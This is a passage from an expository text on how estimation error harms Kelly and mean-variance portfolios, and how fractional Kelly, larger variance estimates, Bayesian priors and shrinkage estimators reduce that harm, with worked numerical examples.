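Estimation error can make a larger choice of assets harmful, although in theory it can only help an investor. Kan and Zhou compare the ten assets above with a set of 25 whose best attainable Sharpe ratio is 0.3 a month. For an investor with γ = 3, the larger set raises the attainable certainty equivalent from 0.67% to 1.5% a month. With 120 months of data, however, their formula gives the plug-in rule an expected certainty equivalent of −1.3% a month with ten assets and −6.7% with 25.

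The loss depends on how many means the investor has to estimate, which can be far fewer than the number of assets. Kardaras and colleagues study markets in which a few funds explain the returns of all assets, apart from noise that earns no reward. The best portfolio then contains only those funds, and they show that the loss of growth is proportional to the number of funds and depends on nothing else about the market. In the capital asset pricing model, a standard theory of stock returns, the only fund is the market as a whole. An investor who accepts this theory and has ten years of data loses 5% of growth a year. One who estimates the means of a hundred stocks separately loses 500%, even with perfect knowledge of the covariances. The quadratic formula cannot be accurate for a loss that large, but an investor holding positions that produce such a figure would not survive long.

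The saving depends on choosing the right funds. Funds that leave out a source of reward lower the growth an investor could attain even with perfect estimates. Kardaras and colleagues warn that an investor with the wrong model may blame poor results on estimation error.

### Error maximization

A portfolio optimizer treats every difference between estimates as a real difference between assets. In *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, Michaud (1989) argued that the main problem with mean-variance optimization is its tendency to maximize the effects of errors in the inputs. This tendency became known as "error maximization." He added that unconstrained optimization can do worse than holding equal amounts of every asset.

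Suppose ten uncorrelated assets all have the running example's true mean of 6% and standard deviation of 20%. After ten years, the highest of the ten sample means is on average 1.54 standard errors too high, or 15.7%, and the lowest is on average −3.7%. An investor who knew the true values would hold 1.5 times wealth in each asset. At these estimates, the plug-in Kelly investor holds 3.9 times wealth in the asset with the highest sample mean and shorts 0.9 times wealth of the one with the lowest. The largest positions are in the assets whose means the investor has overestimated most. The rule also favours assets whose sample variance happens to be too low.

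Correlation makes the weights more extreme. For the two assets from the first section with a correlation of 0.9 and true means of 6%, the correct weights are 0.79 each. Ten years of data will typically show a difference of 2.8 percentage points between the sample means. Dividing by σ²(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation, gives a difference of 7.1 between the weights. The investor might hold 4.3 times wealth in one asset and sell short 2.7 times wealth of the other, although the two are equally good.

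Estimating the covariance matrix adds further errors. When the assets are repackaged into uncorrelated portfolios, each portfolio's variance is an eigenvalue of this matrix. *The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio* (2026) explains that sample eigenvalues are more spread out than the true ones, and that this ruins portfolios built from the inverse matrix. For many assets, the Marčenko–Pastur law gives the size of the effect. If all the true eigenvalues equal 1 and there are six observations per asset, the sample eigenvalues run from about 0.35 to 1.98. Some combinations of assets therefore seem to have about a third of their real variance, and because the optimizer divides by variance, it buys almost three times the correct amount of them.

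As the number of observations falls, the smallest eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix approach zero. *Path Portfolio Optimization* (2026) points out that the matrix has no inverse unless there are more observations than assets, so the plug-in rule cannot be computed. Even with somewhat more observations than assets, a few extreme losses dominate the mean and make it unstable, so the paper reports medians.

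Hu (2026), in *Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*, shows that estimates can make portfolios look too safe by understating the minimum variance needed to reach a given mean return. In a simulation with 50 assets, the true minimum was 0.0328. In five samples of 100 observations each, the estimated minimum was between 0.0105 and 0.0150, less than half the true value. With 1,000 observations, it was between 0.0279 and 0.0325, still too low in all five samples.

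Mark Kritzman, another specialist in portfolio management, called Michaud's argument hype in 2006 on the basis of two example portfolios, and Michaud (2019) replied in a *Comment on* Kritzman's article. Kan and Zhou's formulas show that unstable weights do not necessarily mean a large expected loss. In the case of the two assets with a correlation of 0.9, the long position hedges most of the risk of the short one, and the expected loss from errors in the means is N/(2γT) whatever the correlation. That loss can still be large. Optimized weights that look absurd may do little harm when T is large relative to N, but they can do great damage when it is not.

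### Why the portfolio looks better than it is

The errors that lower true performance also raise the performance that the investor sees in the data. The average squared Sharpe ratio of the estimated portfolio in sample is

E[θ̂²] = (Tθ² + N)/(T − N − 2).

In the ten-asset example this is 12.4/48 = 0.26, which corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of about 0.5 a month, compared with a true ratio of 0.2.

*In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (Jacquier, Muhle-Karbe and Mulligan, 2025) reproduces exact formulas by Kan, Wang and Zheng for the average Sharpe ratio in sample and out of sample. In the ten-asset example, the average is 0.49 in sample and 0.08 out of sample. The next table combines these ratios with Kan and Zhou's results for an investor with γ = 3. All figures are per month, and each standard deviation is the square root of the average variance.

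| | Best portfolio, if known | Plug-in portfolio, in sample | Plug-in portfolio, out of sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean excess return | 1.3% | 8.6% | 1.7% |
| Standard deviation | 6.7% | 17% | 21% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Certainty equivalent | 0.67% | 4.3% | −5.0% |

The investor expects a portfolio worth a certain gain of 4.3% a month but gets one worth a certain loss of 5%. Its mean return out of sample is slightly higher than the best portfolio's because its positions are too large, but the threefold increase in risk more than offsets this.

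A high in-sample Sharpe ratio is also poor evidence that an investor can expect any reward. If all ten assets had a true mean excess return of zero, the average in-sample Sharpe ratio would still be 0.44. The in-sample ratio varies by about 0.11 from sample to sample, so an investor could not tell 0.44 from 0.49.

This optimism arises even without normal returns or the quadratic approximation. Suppose an investor chooses the portfolio with the highest average log return in past data. In those data, it does at least as well as the portfolio with the highest true growth rate, because the investor could have chosen that one too. The optimal portfolio's average log return equals its true growth rate in expectation, so the chosen portfolio's in-sample growth rate is, on average, higher than the best attainable rate. Out of sample, its expected growth rate is lower than that rate, because no portfolio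 can beat the optimal one. As long as the estimates contain errors, the investor therefore overestimates, on average, both the growth of the chosen portfolio and the growth that the market offers.

*Objective and subjective entropy measures of portfolio suboptimality* (2026) compares a portfolio's true shortfall with the advantage it appears to have to someone who believes it is optimal. In the running example the two are equal. An investor who estimates the mean at 9% holds 2.25 times wealth and believes that this adds 1.1 percentage points of growth a year compared with holding the optimal 1.5, when it actually lowers growth by 1.1 points.

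Jacquier and colleagues explain the false profit by splitting a strategy's profit into the part that an investor with perfect knowledge would earn, a part due to misestimation, and a part due to overfitting. The misestimation part averages zero both in and out of sample. The overfitting part comes from multiplying the noise in the estimates by the noise in returns. In sample it is the same noise, so the product is positive on average, but out of sample the two are independent, so the product averages zero. In the paper's model, each asset's expected return depends on several trading signals, and the false profit per period equals the number of assets times the number of signals, divided by the number of observations.

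Simulations of commodity futures with this model used momentum signals, which forecast returns from past price changes. A strategy tested on ten years of data kept only about 30% of its Sharpe ratio on new data, while a common rule of thumb is to expect half. Adding assets usually lowered this percentage. Each new asset raised the out-of-sample Sharpe ratio if the assets were independent and the same signal worked equally well on all of them, but not if the average correlation between them was just 10%.

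*Performance analysis and optimal selection of large mean-variance portfolios under estimation risk* (Rubio, Mestre and Palomar, 2011) showed that when the number of assets is comparable to the number of observations, even portfolios built with improved estimators such as shrinkage have estimated risks that are too low and estimated returns that are too high. The consequences are severe for a Kelly investor, because the volatility of the Kelly portfolio equals its Sharpe ratio. Kardaras and colleagues note that recent studies of American stocks have estimated attainable annual Sharpe ratios above 2. An investor who bet according to such an estimate would hold a portfolio with an annual volatility above 200%.

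### Is betting too much worse than betting too little?

On the growth curve, betting too much reduces growth by the same amount as betting too little by an equal margin, and an estimated mean is equally likely to be too high or too low. *Objective and subjective entropy measures of portfolio suboptimality* proves that the growth gap is quadratic for any portfolio in continuous time, even when means and variances change. Gamblers and investors often say that it is worse to bet too much than too little, which is false on the growth curve but has some truth for reasons the curve doesn't capture.

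The position is proportional to 1/σ̂², so it rises steeply as the variance estimate falls. If the investor in the running example estimates the variance 50% too high, the position drops from 1.5 to 1.0 and growth from 4.5% to 4.0%. If the estimate is 50% too low, the position doubles to 3.0 and growth drops to zero. *Optimal Betting* (Hakobyan and Lototsky, 2025) warns that estimation errors can lead to overbetting and then ruin. It cites a proof by Han, Yu and Mathew that the plug-in rule overestimates the Kelly weights on average when log returns are normal.

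With ten years of daily data on a single asset, the variance estimate is accurate enough that its error matters little. The error does matter with many assets, as the 25% excess in Kan and Zhou's example shows, and when volatility changes. An investor who used the 11% volatility of 1962–66 to size a position in a market like that of 1930–34, with the same mean, would hold about 17 times the Kelly position. An investor who made the opposite mistake, overestimating volatility, would lose only part of the attainable growth.

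Bets with large discrete outcomes add another asymmetry. In the earlier example, where the gambler's bets win 60% of the time, overestimating that chance loses more than underestimating it by the same amount. The difference is small for a ten-point error. A gambler who believes the chance is 70% stakes 40% of wealth and loses 0.2% a bet, while one who believes it is 50% stakes nothing and stays even. The difference is larger for a twenty-point error. A gambler who believes the chance is 80% stakes 60% of wealth and loses 8.5% a bet, while one who believes it is 40% stakes 20% on the other side, if the game allows it, and loses 6.1%.

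A cautious gambler who cannot bet on the other side stays out and loses nothing. Many investors are in this position because they cannot or will not sell short. By investing too little, they can lose at most the attainable growth, 4.5% a year in the running example, while the loss from investing too much has no limit. With ten years of data and no short sales, the average loss is 3.7 percentage points, of which overestimates of the mean account for 2.5 and underestimates for 1.2. Ruling out short sales raises the investor's average excess growth from −0.5% to 0.8% because it removes the worst consequences of a low estimate.

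Overestimating the mean slightly reduces growth about as much as underestimating it by the same amount, although the larger position is riskier. For large errors in the mean, and for errors in the variance, overbetting is clearly worse than underbetting.

### How far the results depend on the assumptions

Kan and Zhou assume that returns are independent and normal and that their distribution never changes. The formula for the loss from errors in the means, N/(2γT), holds for any independent returns with a fixed mean and a finite variance, because it depends only on the variance of a sample mean. The formulas for the loss from errors in the covariance matrix, and from the interaction between the two kinds of error, require normal returns and generally understate the loss when returns have fat tails.

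Without assuming that returns are normally distributed, Hu shows that the error in the estimated optimum shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. The size of the error depends on the third and fourth moments of returns as well as on their means and variances. The fourth moment measures how common extreme returns are. In simulations with a distribution whose fourth moment is infinite, the error had a long tail on one side even with 10,000 observations, so a normal approximation would be misleading.

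Dependence between returns can also increase the loss, because it can raise the standard error of the mean, and the loss grows with the square of that error. In the running example, a monthly autocorrelation of 0.1 that fades geometrically raises the loss by 22%, from 5% to 6.1% a year.

Jacquier and colleagues relax the assumption that expected returns stay constant. Their formulas require the signals to be independent from one period to the next, but in simulations with more persistent signals the results hardly changed unless the persistence was extreme. They also let the investor estimate the covariance matrix, which made almost no difference to the Sharpe ratio with 20 assets. With 500 assets and fewer than 500 observations, the out-of-sample Sharpe ratio was close to zero. However, the Sharpe ratio stays the same when all positions are too large by the same factor, so this test leaves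 out part of the loss that Kan and Zhou measure.

Their investor still estimates a relationship between signals and returns that never changes. If the mean drifts, more data cannot eliminate the loss. In the running example, with a drift of one percentage point a year, the standard error never falls below 4.5 points. That error reduces growth by an average of 2.5 percentage points a year, more than half the growth the asset offers when its mean is 6%.

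## Taking smaller positions: larger variance estimates and fractional Kelly

In Kan and Zhou's ten-asset example, the plug-in rule makes positions 25% too large on average, and random errors in the weights cause an even larger loss than the excess size does. An investor can reduce both losses by multiplying every position by the same number below 1 and moving the rest into the riskless asset. This leaves the mix of risky assets and the out-of-sample Sharpe ratio unchanged, but the multiplier is difficult to choose.

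### Larger variance estimates

To estimate a variance from T past returns, an investor adds up their squared deviations from the sample mean and divides by a number close to T. Dividing by T gives the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed returns most probable if returns are normal. This estimate is slightly too low on average, because the sample mean lies closer to the sampled returns than the true mean does. Dividing by T − 1 removes the bias.

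But a position depends on the inverse of the variance, and the inverse of an unbiased estimate is too high on average. Suppose an estimate is equally likely to be half or one and a half times the true variance. It is right on average, but its inverse averages 1.33 times the correct value. With N assets and normal returns, the investor has to divide by T − N − 2 to make the inverse of the estimated covariance matrix, and therefore the weights, right on average.

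Using a smaller divisor in the variance estimate makes the estimate larger and the position smaller. Kan and Zhou prove that dividing by T − 1 gives a higher expected certainty equivalent than dividing by T, and that dividing by T − N − 2 gives a higher one still, whatever the true means and covariances. The maximum likelihood weights, which come from dividing by T, do worst of the three, although they are the most efficient estimate of the true weights when the record is very long.

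A Bayesian investor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown means μ and covariances Σ, and updates it with the data. The investor then chooses the best portfolio for the predictive distribution of the next return, which combines the ordinary noise in returns with the remaining uncertainty about μ and Σ. That uncertainty makes the risky assets riskier. With a diffuse prior, which expresses no opinion about μ and Σ, the investor therefore holds T/(T + 1) times the position from the T − N − 2 divisor. Kan and Zhou prove that this smaller position does better still, for every possible μ and Σ.

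They also find a rule that always beats the Bayesian one. It multiplies the plug-in weights by

c₃ = (T − N − 1)(T − N − 4) / [T(T − 2)].

The table below applies their formulas to the ten-asset example with 60 months of data and γ = 3, where the attainable certainty equivalent is 0.67% a month.

| Rule | Multiple of the plug-in weights | Average position relative to the true optimum | Expected certainty equivalent, per month |
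| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Divide by T | 1 | 1.25 | −5.0% |
| Divide by T − 1 | 0.98 | 1.23 | −4.8% |
| Divide by T − N − 2 | 0.80 | 1.00 | −2.9% |
| Bayesian, diffuse prior | 0.79 | 0.98 | −2.8% |
| c₃ | 0.65 | 0.81 | −1.7% |

The c₃ rule does best even though its positions are 19% too small on average. If an investor whose positions are right on average cuts them all by 10%, the growth lost to random errors falls by 19%, because this loss is proportional to the square of the position. The growth lost by making positions slightly too small on average is negligible, because the growth curve is flat near its peak.

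The c₃ rule corrects only for errors in the covariance matrix. Its multiplier is the best one when the Sharpe ratio is so high that errors in the means hardly matter. Kan and Zhou's formulas imply that the rule beats cash when θ² exceeds N/T. In the example, beating cash takes 250 months of data with the c₃ rule, compared with 296 with the plug-in rule.

With few assets or frequent data, the choice of divisor matters little. For one asset and ten years of monthly returns, c₃ is 0.96. For the ten assets, switching from monthly to daily returns over five years raises it from 0.65 to 0.98. But daily returns don't make the estimated means more accurate, and an investor who wants to allow for errors in the means has to reduce the position much more.

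### The best multiplier for one asset

Suppose the investor knows σ and estimates the mean excess return from T years of data. Instead of the plug-in Kelly position μ̂/σ², the investor holds c times as much. On average the position is cf*, which is too small by (1 − c)f*. Around that average it varies randomly, with variance c²/(σ²T). Multiplying the squared bias plus the variance by σ²/2 gives the expected loss of growth:

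½[(1 − c)²θ² + c²/T].

The first term is the cost of holding too little on average, and the second is the cost of random errors. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives

c* = θ²/(θ² + 1/T).

At this multiplier, the investor keeps a share c* of the attainable growth, or c*θ²/2.

In the running example, θ² is 0.09, and ten years of data give c* = 0.09/0.19 = 0.47. With this fraction, expected excess growth is 2.1% a year, compared with −0.5% for the full plug-in position. The next table shows expected excess growth for records of different lengths. The attainable rate is 4.5% in every row.

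| Years of data | c* | Full plug-in Kelly | Half Kelly | Best multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.31 | −5.5% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 0.47 | −0.5% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 20 | 0.64 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| 50 | 0.82 | 3.5% | 3.1% | 3.7% |

Half Kelly is optimal when θ² = 1/T, which means that the true mean equals the standard error of its estimate. At that point, full plug-in Kelly only matches Treasury bills. In the running example, this happens at about 11 years. After ten years, the standard error is 6.3 points and the true mean is 6%, so the best multiplier is just under one half.

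The investor doesn't need to find c* precisely. Expected growth is a parabola in c, so any multiplier below twice c* beats Treasury bills on average. Half Kelly beats full plug-in Kelly until the investor has more than 3/θ² years of data, or 33 years in the example. With ten years of data and a true mean of 12%, half Kelly would earn 12.3% a year and full Kelly 13.0%. If the true mean were 3%, half Kelly would lose 0.4% a year and full Kelly 3.9%.

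Ruling out short sales changes the answer only slightly. If the investor in the example stays out whenever the estimated mean is negative, the best multiplier rises to 0.54 and expected growth to 2.7%.

### Many assets and an unknown Sharpe ratio

With N assets and a known covariance matrix, the same trade-off gives θ²/(θ² + N/T), because there are N means to estimate. If the investor also estimates the covariances, Kan and Zhou show that the best multiplier is

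c* = c₃ × θ²/(θ² + N/T).

In the ten-asset example with 60 months of data, the second factor is 0.19 and c* is 0.13. The expected certainty equivalent becomes positive, at 0.10% a month, but this is only 16% of what an investor with perfect knowledge could attain. The next table gives expected certainty equivalents for the same ten assets as percentages of that attainable value.

| Months of data | c* | Plug-in rule | c₃ rule | Best multiplier |
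| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 0.13 | −747% | −256% | 16% |
| 120 | 0.26 | −198% | −98% | 29% |
| 240 | 0.44 | −27% | −4% | 47% |
| 480 | 0.63 | 41% | 47% | 64% |

The best multiplier avoids disastrous losses, but it doesn't correct errors in the assets' relative weights. With 60 months of data, the ten-asset portfolio has an out-of-sample Sharpe ratio of about 0.08 at any size, so even a correctly sized position earns little.

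The formula for c* is also hard to apply in practice because it contains the true Sharpe ratio, which depends on the same unknown means. Substituting the sample value θ̂², which averages 0.26 in the ten-asset example when the true value is 0.04, would make the second factor about 0.6 instead of 0.19.

Kan and Zhou give an unbiased estimate of the squared Sharpe ratio,

[(T − N − 2)θ̂² − N]/T,

but it can be negative. In the ten-asset example this would happen in about four samples out of ten. They therefore use an adjusted version that Kubokawa, Robert and Saleh proposed in 1993. It stays close to the unbiased estimate when θ̂² is large and remains positive when θ̂² is small.

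The problem is serious even with one asset. An investor in the running example who estimates the mean at 3% after ten years would calculate a multiplier of 0.18, while one who estimates it at 12% would calculate 0.78. The investor therefore reduces the position least when the estimated mean is highest, which is when it is most likely to be too high. Averaged over all possible ten-year samples, expected growth under this rule is about 0.7% a year, compared with −0.5% under the full plug-in rule and 2.1% with a multiplier fixed at one half before looking at the data.

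An investor who can put a ceiling on the Sharpe ratio does not have to estimate it. Kan and Zhou show that if θ is at most θ̄, using θ̄ in the formula for c* always beats c₃. The ceiling must be realistic to help much. With 60 months of data on the ten assets, a ceiling of 1 a month (about 3.5 a year) still gives an expected certainty equivalent of −1.1% a month. A ceiling of 0.3 a month, 1.5 times the true value, beats cash, but only by 0.04% a month.

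### Fractional Kelly as full Kelly with a lower mean

When the true parameters are known, a fractional Kelly investor gives up growth to reduce risk. In practice, fractional Kelly portfolios have often grown faster than full Kelly portfolios, which seems to contradict the theory. Rising and Wyner explain this by showing that fractional Kelly is the same as full Kelly with a different estimate of the mean.

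Let m̂ be the sample mean of an asset's return before subtracting the riskless return r, so that μ̂ = m̂ − r. Suppose the investor distrusts m̂ and replaces it with the weighted average αr + (1 − α)m̂, where α is between 0 and 1. Subtracting r from this average leaves (1 − α)(m̂ − r), or (1 − α)μ̂. The full Kelly position is then

Σ̂⁻¹(1 − α)μ̂ = (1 − α)Σ̂⁻¹μ̂,

which is 1 − α times the plug-in Kelly position. The proof is the same for one asset or many, if m̂ and μ̂ are lists of means and every mean moves toward r by the same proportion. In the running example, an investor who estimates the mean excess return at 9% and bets half Kelly holds 1.125 times wealth in the asset. An investor who lowers the estimate to 4.5% and bets full Kelly holds exactly the same.

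Pulling a noisy estimate toward a fixed target in this way is called shrinkage. Statisticians know how to choose its strength, so Rising and Wyner use their methods to choose the Kelly fraction. They minimize the expected squared error of the estimated means, which gives

α* = V/(V + M),

where V is the sum of the variances of the sample means and M is the sum of the squared mean excess returns. For one asset, V = σ²/T and M = μ², so 1 − α* is θ²/(θ² + 1/T). This is the same multiplier as before.

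With several assets the two approaches can differ, because squared error counts errors of the same size equally, while the growth lost to them depends on correlations. For the first section's two assets, with a correlation of 0.9 and ten years of data, Rising and Wyner's criterion gives a fraction of 0.47 and expected growth of 1.2% a year. The fraction that maximizes expected growth is 0.32, which gives 1.5% a year. Full plug-in Kelly gives −5.3%, so the criterion achieves most of the possible improvement.

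Rising and Wyner also give a simpler formula for long records, α* ≈ V/M, but it is unreliable for short ones. In the running example, it gives 1.11 after ten years, which would mean shrinking the estimate past the riskless rate and betting against the asset. They conclude that fractional Kelly succeeds in practice because it reduces estimation error, and they support this with a simulation.

Han, Yu and Mathew (2019), in *Shrinkage estimation of Kelly portfolios*, propose two corrections to the plug-in Kelly weights. The first removes their upward bias. The second is a shrinkage estimator, with an explicit formula, that minimizes the expected loss of growth. Hakobyan and Lototsky point out that both corrections lead to fractional Kelly strategies. In simulations by Han and colleagues, the shrinkage estimator loses the least growth, followed by the unbiased weights and then the plug-in weights.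 Their paper also includes a test on American stocks.

We would expect that ranking from the trade-off between bias and random error. With one asset and ten years of monthly data, removing the upward bias reduces the plug-in position by less than 3%. Minimizing the expected loss of growth cuts it by more than half in the running example.

### Bets on an estimated probability

Gamblers have the same problem when they estimate a probability of winning. Baker and McHale (2013), in *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty*, show that the bettor should stake less than the Kelly formula gives for the estimated probability. They give a rough correction that bettors can calculate by hand, and test their methods in simulations and on tennis bets.

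Morse, in *Fractional Kelly*, works through their model. A bet pays b dollars for every dollar staked, and the true probability of winning is p. The bettor's estimate q varies randomly around p. The Kelly stake for that estimate is f(q) = q − (1 − q)/b, but the bettor stakes only kf(q). For each k, the model averages the growth rate

p ln(1 + bkf(q)) + (1 − p) ln(1 − kf(q))

over all the estimates the bettor might have made. The true probability p determines how often the bet wins, while the estimate q determines only the stake.

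Morse calculated this average for an even-money bet with a 70% chance of winning. When the standard deviation of the estimate was 20 percentage points, the best k was about one half. At 5 points, it was close to 1. The quadratic approximation to log wealth gives almost the same answers. For an even-money bet with a small edge, the best fraction is roughly

k* = f*²/(f*² + 4s²),

where f* is the true Kelly stake and s is the standard deviation of the estimated probability. With f* = 0.4, the formula gives 0.50 for s = 0.2 and 0.94 for s = 0.05. It has the same form as the multiplier for an asset, with the variance of the estimated stake, 4s², in place of 1/T.

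For the gambler in the first section, whose bets win 60% of the time, f* is 0.2. If the gambler estimates the probability from 24 past bets, s is 10 percentage points and the best fraction is 0.5. Betting full Kelly on an estimate from 24 bets gives an expected growth rate of about zero. With 96 past bets, s falls to 5 percentage points and the best fraction rises to 0.8.

Baker and McHale prove that, in their model, full Kelly is never best if the estimate contains any error, whatever the distribution of errors. Morse notes that the proof requires that the bettor can take either side of the bet. Many bettors cannot, but shrinking still helped in the one-asset example without short sales.

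The best fraction also depends on the bettor's loss function, a formula for how bad each possible error is. *Modified Kelly Criterion*, by Chu, Wu and Swartz, derives stakes from several loss functions for sports bets in which the probability of winning is unknown and often overestimated. The stakes differed markedly between loss functions, but all were smaller than the Kelly stake in the cases studied.

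A bettor can also learn from the odds. *Never Go Full Kelly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the bookmaker or the market usually has information that the bettor lacks. If the odds imply a probability m and the bettor's estimate is q, the Kelly stake is (q − m)/(1 − m). A bettor who gives weight k to the estimate and 1 − k to the market uses the probability kq + (1 − k)m instead. This differs from m by k(q − m), so the stake is k times the original.

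In 2020, for example, betting markets gave Joe Biden about a 60% chance of winning the presidential election, while the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave him about 90%. A Kelly bettor who fully trusted the forecast would have staked 75% of their wealth. One who weighted the forecast and the market equally would have used a probability of 75% and staked 37.5%, which is half Kelly.

In the post's simple model, the weights depend on how precise the two estimates are. A bettor who knows as much as the market, but knows different things, should bet half Kelly, and one who knows half as much should bet a third Kelly. But averaging can be wrong when the two sides have independent evidence for the same conclusion. A detective who thinks a suspect is 40% likely to be guilty, and hears that a colleague with separate evidence says 20%, may have reason to go above 40%. Bettors will find this hard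 to judge, because they can't tell from the odds what evidence lies behind them.

### The Bayesian objection

The post also uses Baker and McHale's model to argue that uncertainty about a probability is a separate reason to bet less than full Kelly. A commenter in the *Never Go Full Kelly* exchange objected that this uncertainty does not change the best bet for someone with logarithmic utility.

The objection has a short proof. Suppose a bettor has combined all the evidence into a posterior distribution, the distribution of p after updating a prior with data. For each possible p, the expected log growth from staking f is p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f). Because p enters this expression only linearly, averaging over the posterior gives

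p̄ ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p̄) ln(1 − f),

where p̄ is the posterior mean. The spread of the posterior has dropped out. A bettor who puts the probability at exactly 60% and one who thinks it equally likely to be 50% or 70% should stake the same amount, namely full Kelly on 60%.

Browne and Whitt (1996), in *Portfolio choice and the Bayesian Kelly criterion*, prove a similar result for a gambler who bets repeatedly and keeps learning. The best stake is a linear function of the posterior mean outcome of the next bet. The gambler adjusts the stake as results come in, but never has to reduce it just because the posterior is wide.

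The post's author replied that the two sides were taking different averages. Baker and McHale's model fixes the true probability and averages over the estimates a bettor might make, and this average favours a smaller bet. In the objection, the bettor's information is fixed and the average is over the true probabilities consistent with it, which favours full Kelly.

They also disagreed about calibration. A bettor is calibrated if the events to which they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. The author assumed calibrated estimates throughout, and gave the example of someone who rates every match at 50–50, who may be calibrated but shouldn't bet. The commenter replied that this person shouldn't bet because the other side knows more about sport, which is a reason to learn from the odds. If the estimates are calibrated, betting full Kelly on them gives the best long-run growth unless the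 bettor has further information.

The commenter is right about the mathematics, but Baker and McHale's model uses estimates that are correct on average for a given true probability, such as the share of wins in a past record, rather than posterior means. Such estimates are usually not calibrated. Suppose a gambler can choose among many kinds of even-money bet, whose chances of winning average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and has seen 24 trials of each. A bet that won 18 of its 24 trials has a raw estimate of 75%, but most bets with such good records were lucky. If the chances follow a beta distribution, the standard choice for an unknown probability, the posterior mean is 62.5%.

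The full Kelly stake is 25% at the corrected probability of 62.5% and 50% at the raw 75%. The Bayesian therefore bets half Kelly on the raw estimate, and does the same for any other record of 24 trials. The two sides disagree only about whether to describe this stake as a full bet on a corrected probability or a fraction of a bet on an uncorrected one.

Li (2026), in *The Axiomatic Trader*, shows that this also holds for investments. Suppose the Sharpe ratios of the strategies an investor might consider follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, and the error in each estimated Sharpe ratio has standard deviation τ. The posterior mean of a strategy's excess return is the raw estimate times

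s²/(s² + τ²),

and full Kelly on the posterior mean is this fraction of plug-in Kelly. With T years of data on one asset, τ² is 1/T. The fraction is c* again, with the typical squared Sharpe ratio s² in place of the unknown θ². When s equals τ, the fraction is one half and full Kelly on the raw estimates has zero expected growth.

A Bayesian investor whose prior is centred on no edge therefore uses the same multiplier. This investor doesn't need to know the true Sharpe ratio, but has to make a judgment about s instead. With ten years of data, the multiplier is 0.09 if s is 0.1, 0.47 if s is 0.3, and 0.91 if s is 1.

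A diffuse prior puts no limit on s, so a mean excess return of 60% a year is as plausible in advance as one of 6%. The posterior mean is then the sample mean. Markov shows that uncertainty about the mean merely adds to the variance of the next return. In the running example, the standard error of the mean after ten years is about half a percentage point a month, while monthly returns have a standard deviation of 5.8%. The extra variance reduces the position by less than 1%, which is why the diffuse-prior rule has so little effect in Kan and Zhou's table.

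In Markov's model, an investor who cannot update has a reason to make smaller bets. If the price follows a random walk with an uncertain trend, the variance from ordinary noise grows in proportion to time, but the variance from uncertainty about the trend grows with the square of time. An investor with ten years of data who has to hold a fixed position for ten more years would face twice the usual variance, and so would hold half as much, even with a diffuse prior. This reason does not apply to an investor who can adjust the position each month.

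Kan and Zhou's result that c₃ always beats the diffuse-prior rule depends on the diffuse prior, so it doesn't show that Bayesian methods in general fail here. The diffuse prior is not a real probability distribution because it spreads its weight evenly over an infinite range. Under a proper prior, one whose probabilities add up to 1, the Bayesian rule has the highest possible average performance. No other rule can beat it for every true μ and Σ, because that rule would then have a higher average.

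A prior centred on zero suits newly discovered trading strategies, most of which probably have little or no edge. For the stock market as a whole, an investor may have good reason to expect a positive excess return. Suppose the prior mean is 5% and the prior standard deviation equals the standard error of the sample mean. If the sample mean is −1%, the posterior mean is 2%, so the investor should buy the asset, whereas a fractional Kelly investor using the sample mean would sell it short.

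Li warns against making the correction twice. An investor who has already pulled the estimated mean toward zero, and then bets half Kelly to allow for estimation error, is holding too little. If one half was the right fraction to begin with, the investor ends up with a quarter of the plug-in position and gives up a quarter of the growth still available. Li's own rule caps the Kelly fraction at

1/[1 + d/(ρ²n)],

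where d is the number of parameters the researcher has fitted, n is the number of independent observations and ρ is the highest Sharpe ratio per period that any strategy could plausibly have. Fitting ten means to 60 months of data, with a ceiling of 0.2 a month, gives 0.19. This is the same as the second factor in Kan and Zhou's c*. Someone who bets full Kelly on raw estimates is therefore implying that they have far more data than they need for the number of parameters they fitted.

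### Smaller positions out of risk aversion

Even someone who knew the true parameters might bet less than full Kelly. In the 60% game, a Kelly gambler loses almost half their wealth after three losses in a row, and many people would find such swings unbearable. *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* presents fractional Kelly as the usual remedy for this short-term risk and describes estimation risk as an open problem.

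Several ways of measuring risk aversion lead to a fractional Kelly portfolio. Rising and Wyner show that an investor who minimizes lost growth plus λ times the variance of returns should hold 1/(1 + 2λ) of the Kelly position, so λ = 0.5 gives half Kelly. Markov subtracts a penalty for the variance of log wealth from expected log wealth, and suggests this could explain why so many practitioners use half Kelly.

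Hakobyan and Lototsky apply a similar penalty to an even-money bet with a 75% chance of winning, for which full Kelly is 50% of wealth. With their penalty set at 1, the best stake is about 20%. The growth rate falls from 13% to 8% a bet, but the variance of log growth falls by about 86%. They also show that any fraction below full Kelly can be justified by some penalty on this variance, so we cannot tell from a bettor's choice of half Kelly alone whether they feared losses or distrusted their estimates.

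As the record grows, the fraction that allows for estimation error rises toward 1 if the distribution of returns does not change, while the fraction that reflects risk aversion stays the same. An investor with both concerns should multiply the two fractions. Li shows that, under the quadratic approximation, the correction for estimation error, c, is the same at every level of risk aversion γ, so the final position is c/γ times the plug-in Kelly position. An investor with γ = 2 would hold half Kelly if the true mean were known, but should hold about 0.24 of the plug-in Kelly position with ten years of data in the running example.

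## Shrinking means and covariances before optimizing

Cutting every position by the same factor limits an investor's risk but leaves the relative weights, and the errors in them, unchanged. To improve the mix of assets, the investor has to change the estimates that go into the optimizer. Most methods for this are forms of shrinkage.

### Three or more means

In 1956 the statistician Charles Stein proved a result that many people still find hard to believe. Someone who estimates three or more means at once can always do better than the sample averages, whatever the true means are, if the aim is to minimize the expected total squared error. Stein and Willard James later published an explicit formula. For N independent sample means x₁, …, x_N, each with error variance s², the James-Stein estimate of mean i is

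(1 − (N − 2)s² / (x₁² + … + x_N²)) × x_i.

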